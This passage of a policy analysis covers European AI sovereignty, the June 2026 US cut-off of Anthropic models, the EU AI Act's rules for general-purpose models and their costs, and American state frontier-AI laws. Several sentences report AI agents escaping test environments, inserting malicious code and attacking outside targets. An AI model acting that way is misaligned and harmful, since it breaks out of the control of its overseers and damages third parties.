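It is also unclear when Europe would have caught up. Mistral recently raised €3 billion, about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter alone. Mensch says that Mistral Large 4 took a fraction of the computation some competitors used and beats some of the leading Chinese models in certain tests. If independent testers confirm this, Mistral may be able to compete on a modest budget with other companies behind the frontier, but it would still have to overtake leaders that keep improving. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports that research commissioned by CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American, puts the cost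 of sovereign AI for the EU at €115 billion over ten years. The EU's own upper estimate is €18 billion. CCIA's members sell what Europe would be replacing, so they have reason to want a high figure. But even their figure averages €11.5 billion a year, only a little more than Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter.

Von der Leyen doubts that Europe has to catch up. She told Parliament that Europeans need not be "the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025. Von der Leyen expects the gains to come from using AI in factories, hospitals, farms and energy grids.

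In a column for Le Monde, Mensch called this view "a fundamental error". The view's supporters compare AI to the internet, where the value lay in creating new applications. Mensch replies that nobody owned the internet's open protocols, whereas a closed model belongs to a company, and the model determines what any application built on it can do. The owner can raise prices, withdraw a version that customers rely on, or cut off access without notice. In his view, a Europe without its own models would get second-tier export versions.

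### The June cut-off and the fear of dependence

Europeans had already seen how suddenly access could end. On 12 June 2026, three months before Amodei's essay, the Trump administration used export controls to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models at the time. Accounts differ on who lost access. The European AI Forum, a Brussels umbrella group that Abbou also heads, describes in its press release *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call — This Is the Reckoning* (2026) a directive that covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working on the models at Anthropic. thezvi writes in *AI #173* that the order shut both models down. Zonebourse's *Mistral AI menacée de disparaître ?* mentions only "some" foreigners. Anthropic may have switched the models off for everyone because it had no quick way to sort users by nationality, but that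 is a guess.

The government said it imposed the restriction because somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models had similar flaws. According to the European AI Forum, officials published neither the directive nor its legal basis, and didn't say exactly how long it would last. Zonebourse reported in July that Washington had lifted the restriction.

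OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Later in June the White House told it not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites a staff memo in which Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period. Altman had told officials that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach.

The European AI Forum responded within two days, asking the European Commission and national governments to hold an AI sovereignty summit, triple public investment in European models, audit how far public authorities and critical infrastructure depend on foreign AI, and favour European suppliers in public procurement. It warned that Washington could shut down the American AI systems used by hospitals, energy providers and banks at any moment. That warning goes somewhat beyond the June order, which covered two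 models and proved temporary. But a hospital that builds a service on a foreign model can't know which models the next order will cover or how long it will last.

The money at stake also explains the anxiety. Zonebourse puts Europe's total wage bill at about €9 trillion a year, so if AI did a tenth of the work, that work could be worth nearly €1 trillion a year. The site offers this only as an order of magnitude, and suppliers would collect only part of it. Even so, two foreign suppliers could have great influence over prices and public services. A 2025 note written with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that countries without their own cutting-edge models, or the hardware to train them, would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

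Europe could reduce its dependence without building the world's best model. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, the Finnish foreign minister compares computing capacity to the emergency supplies that Finland keeps. She argues that a country should know where anything essential comes from, who controls it, and what happens if the country loses access. She adds that this has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI.

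Auphan suspects that American companies want a slowdown to keep Europeans dependent on them. The June episode gives little support to this suspicion. Anthropic argued against the order, which took its best products away from paying customers, and the government did not need a pacing law to issue it. A law that gave American officials a regular power to block releases could still make such cut-offs easier, particularly if officials could approve a model for Americans but not for foreigners.

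A slowdown that applied to every developer could prolong Europe's dependence on American AI, while one that applied only to the American laboratories could shorten it. Access to open-weight models matters at least as much, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the US government decides. A rule that deterred developers from publishing such models would probably prolong Europe's dependence more than a rule that slowed Anthropic and OpenAI.

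### Europeans who want stronger limits

The Reuters article of 18 September listed von der Leyen among the policymakers who shared the companies' concerns. That is misleading, because two days earlier she had backed the American laboratories' call to slow down (Reuters, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026). "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said.

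That sentence won't persuade anyone who thinks the developers are protecting their lead. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she also gave better evidence, pointing to agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. She promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts, and to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating and verifying models. In the same speech she said that Europe must increase its computing power and find new ways to finance promising start-ups, though she gave no figures. She evidently sees no conflict between slowing the frontier and building up European capacity.

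On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the appeal "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 political leaders who endorsed it, among them von der Leyen, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz and the Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez. They want companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

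The appeal answers Kersting's objection better than Amodei's September plan does, because governments would help set the standards and the evaluators would be independent. To limit dependence, it also calls for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. But it is not binding and sets no thresholds. It doesn't call for slower development either, so not all signatories support pacing. Merz could sign it without contradicting his digital ministry, since evaluators can test a model while development continues.

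Leaders from eight of the EU's 27 member states backed the appeal. France was not among the listed signatories, nor were Britain, the United States or China. Macron also wants stronger oversight, but he wants every region to develop its own language models, and he told the General Assembly that France intends to take part in the race for frontier AI. If mandatory testing applied to European models, it would cost Mistral money and take time. That may have made the French government cautious, but nothing on record shows that this is why France is not listed.

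Even the European governments that agree on limits have little power over the companies. The Brussels Times article points out that Europe has the most complete rules for frontier AI, yet von der Leyen's speech and the leaders' appeal had no visible effect on the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that month. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it can't stop an American company from training one in the United States.

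### The Chinese objection

The Chinese accusation sounds much like Mistral's. The state-backed Global Times, which had complained of "regulatory monopolies", also claimed that Amodei wants to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Five days later, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) gave the motive as "maintaining market dominance" and noted that the same American companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke in more general terms, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

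China has firmer grounds than Europe for saying the plan is meant to hold it back. Amodei openly asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation, while Mistral has to infer hostile intent from a plan that doesn't single out European firms. The charge of "regulatory monopolies" is less convincing, because an American safety law by itself would help Chinese developers catch up.

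Beijing, like the Europeans, has commercial reasons to object, but Chinese officials don't dismiss the danger. Two Chinese agencies, one for standards and one for the internet, have said that AI may go beyond human control and needs monitoring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The state newspaper China Daily wants China included in any global safety framework.

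Including China would do little for the European companies. Mensch wants Europe to build its own models so that it depends on neither the United States nor China, and a safety agreement between the two could leave Europe following rules it had no part in writing.

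## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei asked for in September had been mandatory for the most advanced models in the EU since August 2025, and that Amodei's essay never mentions Europe. The Act is milder than his proposals because it doesn't limit how fast developers may improve their models. But it has a compute threshold and fines, and has been the subject of several years of lobbying, so it is a better test of the charge of regulatory capture than a plan that nobody has enacted.

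### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier covers nearly every general-purpose model on sale in the EU, wherever its developer is based. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the threshold as 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about one five-thousandth of Grok 4's. The developer must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* exempts open-source models from the first two duties if the licence is free and the developer publishes the weights and architecture.

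The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model trained with less compute if it judges the model equally capable or influential. Open-source models in this tier lose the exemptions that other open-source models receive.

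Article 55 requires developers in the upper tier to test their models with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against hackers, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* lists some of the code's deadlines for reporting an incident after the developer learns of it: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death caused by a model.

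A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it knows that the model will. This deadline can fall before training ends because developers are expected to plan their computing in advance, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. Developers may estimate training compute by any method accurate to within 30%, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have slightly exceeded the threshold without knowing it.

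Companies that adapt another company's model are mostly exempt from these duties. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, they count as providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, according to Mayer Brown, they are responsible only for their own changes. Most European AI companies build on existing models, so this exemption probably matters more to them than the relief for open source.

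Small developers get less help. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for them to comply, but the model rules have no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP takes on the same basic duties as Google. The maximum fine is even harsher on small firms, because it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A company with yearly revenue of €50 million therefore risks a fine of up to 30% of its revenue, compared with 3% for a company with €50 billion. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and is unlikely to demand the maximum from a start-up, but cautious investors will still take it into account.

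### Who is in the upper tier

The upper tier contained no European company when negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, counted only two private developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOP: the American companies OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, Inflection. Even a threshold of 10²⁴ would have added only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu.

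Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. He estimated that a training run at the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $10 million, and guessed that Mistral had already spent more than that on one model. LexisNexis, citing estimates by Epoch AI, later placed OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 above the threshold. Mistral is the only European developer of the three. Mistral Large 4 is probably above the threshold too, although Mistral says the model took a fraction of the compute that some competitors used.

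Grok 4 had exceeded the upper tier's threshold fiftyfold a year earlier, so by late 2026 the tier must include the current models of the leading American laboratories. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this tier. Outside estimates are a rougher guide because developers seldom disclose their training compute.

The threshold covers cheaper training runs every year. At the rate chips have been getting cheaper, the training run that Clark priced at about $10 million in early 2024 would have cost less than $4 million by the autumn of 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

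Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, which it can do without a new law. It can draw on six reports on classifying models from its own research centre, including one on compute thresholds (JRC 2025). Raising the threshold tenfold would keep Grok 4 in the upper tier and exempt many weaker models from that tier's rules. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, those rules will apply to more of the firms behind the leaders each year, even without regulatory capture.

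### The lobbying of 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, in an Article 28b on what it called foundation models. The Future Society considered that version the most heavy-handed of those under discussion. The negotiators moved away from it in the adopted law.

| Question | Parliament's Article 28b, June 2023 | The adopted Act |
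|---|---|---|
| Who must assess and reduce risks? | Every provider of a foundation model | Only providers in the upper tier |
| Do open-source models get relief? | No | Yes, from two documentation duties, but only in the lower tier |
| Must the developer set up a quality management system? | Yes | No such duty for models |
| Must it tell the authorities about the model? | Yes, by registering every model in an EU database | Only upper-tier models, by notifying the Commission |

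Several governments and AI companies had lobbied for lighter rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, wanted the law to regulate applications rather than the underlying models. American companies had begun lobbying earlier. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, and Google and Microsoft also wanted lighter duties for suppliers of such systems.

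Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, argued afterwards that European start-ups had served as a Trojan horse for the American companies. Its suspicion grew when Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral in February 2024, less than three months after negotiators reached a deal on the Act. The investment shows that the two companies had common interests, but Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

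This history only partly meets the strict test for capture. Companies wanted weaker rules, and the text became weaker for most developers. But the three governments wanted no binding duties for foundation models, and the Act imposed some anyway, with fines to follow a year after the duties took effect. The change also has a respectable public-interest reason, since a small model is less likely to cause a disaster than a large one. Even The Future Society, which wanted strict rules, assumed that duties should rise with compute.

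It is clearer which way the companies lobbied than what effect their lobbying had. Article 28b covered every developer regardless of size, so it would have served the leading American companies well if they had wanted a barrier against European rivals. They lobbied against rules of that kind. The compromise threshold of 10²⁵ then covered OpenAI but did not initially cover Mistral. If this was capture, it was what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which industry weakens a rule, and European companies took part.

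### The Code of Practice and the calls for delay

After the Act passed, the argument moved to the code of practice. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about two months late (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the Code is a recognised way for a developer to show that it obeys the law, and developers that don't follow it must show this in some other way.

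The Code of Practice's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. The drafts already placed more commitments on this second group. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 2 commitments for every provider and 16 more for those whose models pose systemic risk.

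Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, recommended the Code to companies by saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Critics of regulatory capture could cite that statement in support of their case. Companies that will have to follow a rule usually know most about how to apply it, so their involvement isn't damning, but it does give the firms with the largest policy staffs more chances to shape the wording.

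Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the published signatories of the Code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest. Meta's refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Code favored big technology firms. The large American companies disagreed about the Code, as they later did about pacing, and Mistral, Europe's main developer, signed it along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

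Mistral signed the Code only weeks after asking for the rules to be postponed. On 3 July 2025 it joined Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and others in an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year pause. According to AFP (2025), 46 executives signed it. They said the Act's complexity put at risk "not only the development of European champions" but also the ability of other industries to use AI. The pause would have covered the rules for general-purpose models and those for high-risk systems, which are applications in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices.

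The Commission had said in June that it might pause the law if the compliance tools were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). The Commission published the Code a week after the letter, and the model rules took effect on 2 August as planned. A two-year pause would have helped Mistral, but it would also have freed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the same duties. Most of the signatories buy AI or build it into their products, so the letter is better evidence of European industry's view of the whole Act than of harm from the rules for models.

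In spring 2026, after meeting von der Leyen, the chief executives of Mistral, SAP, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens tried again with a joint article. They asked for "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements", as quoted by The Stack, and for merger rules that would let European companies grow faster. Some critics thought they had misdiagnosed the problem. David Soldani of Rakuten Mobile replied that Europe had fallen behind in computing platforms, and the investor Daniel Keiper-Knorr replied that it needed a single capital market. Both replies fit the evidence on training costs better than the complaint about regulation does, at least for companies that want to build frontier models.

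The result was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Constantin reports that the package left the systemic-risk rules unchanged. European industry therefore won a delay for companies that use AI in sensitive areas, but Mistral, the only one of the seven whose main business is building large models, got no relief from the rules for such models.

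### What compliance costs a model developer

People who argue about the Act often quote costs that don't apply to general-purpose models. In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Those costs fall on the company behind a product such as a recruitment tool, not on a developer that sells only the underlying model.

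The Future Society's memo of December 2023 estimates what model developers would spend on three items in Article 28b: internal evaluations, outside evaluations, and documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, internal evaluations would cost €362,500, assuming five extra people work for three months at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluators would cost €101,162, and documentation and quality management €360,000. Larger models need longer evaluations, so both evaluation costs rise with compute, while the cost of documentation and quality management stays the same. The table adds up the three items and compares the total with the memo's estimate of the cost of building each model, including chips, other hardware, energy and a year's wages.

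| Training compute | Compliance cost per model | Total investment per model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | €1.0 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

As critics of regulation expect, the relative burden is heaviest for the smallest model. Investment rises about 33-fold from the first row to the last, but compliance costs don't double, so they are nearly 20 times larger as a share of investment in the first row. The burden is small in every row, however, and the adopted Act doesn't impose the risk duties on a model in the first row unless the Commission designates it.

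The Future Society used the memo to argue for stricter rules, so it had reason to want a low number. It called its assumptions conservative, and some are, such as assuming that developers would pay for staff on top of their existing testing teams. Others make the share look smaller, such as counting the full purchase price of chips that a developer can reuse for its next model. Compliance costs of €1 million would be about a tenth of the cost of Clark's $10 million training run alone. This overstates the share, because it leaves out wages and failed experiments.

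The memo also leaves out the copyright rules and the cost of protecting a model from hackers, which Article 55 now requires. It was written before serious evaluation became so expensive. It allowed about €410,000 for outside evaluation of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas Anthropic has agreed to pay Accenture an average of $200 million a year. That contract suggests the memo's figures are too low for today's frontier models, though it can't be used to estimate the Act's cost because it goes well beyond what the Act requires.

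Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, takes the opposite view from The Future Society. It argues that many models above the threshold are far smaller than the best-known ones, and that rising compliance costs make them less competitive. The firm gives no figures. If the true cost were ten times the memo's estimate, a developer that released one upper-tier model a year would pay about €10 million, or 0.3% of the €3 billion that Mistral recently raised. That would be a minor expense for Mistral, but it would take a fifth of the cash of a start-up with €50 million in the bank.

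### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year of the model rules, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, and refusing to provide information is itself an offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Sorbonne Université, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The delay helps developers who had models on the market early, though the benefit shrinks as customers move to newer ones.

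The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the model rules, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen later confirmed to dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests.

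Enforcement of the copyright rules thus began with a much larger group than the frontier laboratories. Of the Act's requirements, these are the most likely to affect small developers, because even companies whose models are trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP must provide a training-data summary. Companies that had already joined the informal talks avoided the second set of requests, and a firm with an office in Brussels can more easily maintain a relationship with regulators.

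The enforcement procedure could itself become a fixed cost. Under draft rules from October, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the Commission may impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, adds that a company under investigation could see the file only through outside advisers. Google can easily afford that expense, but a small developer could spend years paying lawyers and have to seek its next round of funding while a fine was still possible.

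So far the Commission has directed its strongest warnings at American laboratories. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

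Four months of enforcement is too short to show an effect on entry or concentration. The best-known European retreat from training models came before the rules applied, when Aleph Alpha, a German start-up once mentioned alongside Mistral, announced in September 2024 that it was moving away from training its own. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, connects such moves with rising training costs and the spread of free models such as Meta's Llama. Aleph Alpha may also have been anticipating the Act, but that would be odd given that it advertised compliance with European rules as a strength of its products. AI Now sees a wider pattern of European companies using compliance to protect their market share. Mistral released Mistral Large 4 two months after enforcement began.

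### Mistral and the Americans

Critics of the Act are right that it burdens Mistral, Europe's one large model developer. Mistral has less money than the American laboratories to meet the same duties, and it can't avoid them because Europe is its home market. An American company can release a model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe once the paperwork is ready, but Mistral would give up its best customers by doing that.

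The Act's safety duties apply mainly to American firms, along with a few Chinese ones, and become more demanding as models become more dangerous. A laboratory whose AI agents break into other companies has more risks to assess, more incidents to report and more to fear from an inspection than a developer some way behind the frontier. By available estimates, Mistral's extra costs from the Act are trivial compared with the price of chips. Mistral has reason to complain about the Act, but nobody has so far shown that the Act has made the company lose its place in the market.

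The rules could come to help the largest American firms or hurt them. If the threshold stays at 10²⁵, it would cover more small developers, including European start-ups without Mistral's €3 billion. But restricting an American model would send some of its European customers to Mistral. It would also support Donald Trump's complaint that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies, the opposite of the charge that safety rules protect them.

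## American state laws and federal bills

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers since 2025. Unlike the EU's rules for frontier models, all three laws have a revenue threshold, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Legislators chose that figure after prolonged complaints that safety rules would crush start-ups.

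### How the objection changed the bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. At first it covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, along with models of similar ability. Start-ups and investors feared that cheaper chips would soon bring start-ups' models above that threshold. Wiener responded by limiting the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and later exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying another developer's model.

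OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator still opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the richest AI firms, and they would hardly have fought the bill if they had seen it as a useful barrier against rivals.

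Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A bill that met his objection would have covered more small developers, which the start-ups feared.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report. The report emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener wrote its findings into his next bill, SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. An early version would have required audits from 2030. A California Assembly committee chose that date to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The law Newsom signed in September 2025 does not require audits, but it includes the $500 million threshold.

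New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

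Illinois followed the same template in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, and added yearly independent audits.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Financial threshold | $100 million training cost | $500 million yearly revenue for the main duties | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
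| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, reasonable care, audits | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Published safety framework, incident reports, registration with a state office | As in SB 53, plus yearly audits |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
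| Date | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are among the firms above both thresholds, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), which describes a federal draft with the same test. SB 1047 would have covered the next generation of models from mostly the same firms. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a Chinese or European company above both thresholds has the same duties as an American one.

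New York's replacement of a spending test with a revenue test helped challengers with rich investors but few customers. Anthropic was one in 2023, when it spent $433 million on compute and had far less than $500 million in revenue. The original test would have covered such a company once it trained a large enough model, but the amended law imposes only the lighter duties on it.

SB 53's lower penalties helped the leading firms. For a training run with $1 billion in computing costs, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. A penalty that grows with the training budget is also harder on large firms than a flat one. Lobbying that weakens sanctions on the richest companies is closer to corrosive capture than to the capture Stigler described.

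New York may also have dropped a clause that would have favored the leading firms. National Law Review describes RAISE as covering models made by distillation, which would have put the firms behind them under the law even if they used far less computation. But the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and that definition doesn't mention distillation.

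### What remains of the small-firm argument

The simplest version of the argument fails because of the $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up with $50 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework in California or pay for an audit in Illinois. If it has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it must still publish a short report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. But the New York law reserves civil enforcement for large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so a small developer that violates it faces little risk of state penalties.

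Even large developers can comply with SB 53 cheaply. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the law light-touch by design. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

There are few reliable estimates of what these laws cost. In the nearest comparison, The Future Society estimated that documentation and quality management under the EU's 2023 draft AI Act would cost €360,000 per model. That would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the American laws' revenue threshold. The estimate excludes audits, and a company that took compliance seriously would spend more than xAI seems to have.

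Trevor Wagener, chief economist of CCIA, a trade group whose members include the largest technology companies, gave a far larger estimate in November 2025: overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate therefore depends mostly on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers every kind of state AI law, so it doesn't measure what SB 53 or RAISE costs a developer.

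Fast-growing challengers have a better complaint. A company takes on the full duties soon after its revenue passes $500 million, and in Illinois a company that qualifies after the audit requirement begins has 90 days to arrange its first audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That is a short time to find a qualified auditor and prepare the records, which would inconvenience a company with half a billion dollars in sales but probably not stop it.

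Developers who modify open-weight models face more uncertainty. Davis Polk explains that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California and New York counts the compute used for both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. If a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and adds a few days of training, it isn't obvious whether the start-up has trained a frontier model. SB 1047 dealt with this through its $10 million exemption, and the EU counts a modifier as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The newer American laws have no such figure. Because of the revenue threshold, most start-ups that adapt open models would owe only the short report, but they may still pay a lawyer to find out what the laws require of them.

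Legislators could also lower the thresholds later, or leave them unchanged while computing gets cheaper. Jack Clark's estimate for the EU threshold implies that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $100 million in early 2024 and less than $40 million by autumn 2026. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These are models, not companies, and the revenue threshold would still keep most of their developers out of the upper tier unless a state abolished it.

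Finally, a company may have to obey different rules in each state. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued in December that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has a point about state technology laws in general. One of his examples was age checks, where some laws require a company to verify ages but restrict the data it could use to do so. His argument applies less to the frontier laws, which have converged on the same two thresholds in all three states and require little of small firms.

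The White House's opposition to a Utah bill suggests that opponents of state laws had concerns beyond small firms' costs. The bill, proposed by Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia, had the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate.

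### Sacks's accusation and OpenAI's change of position

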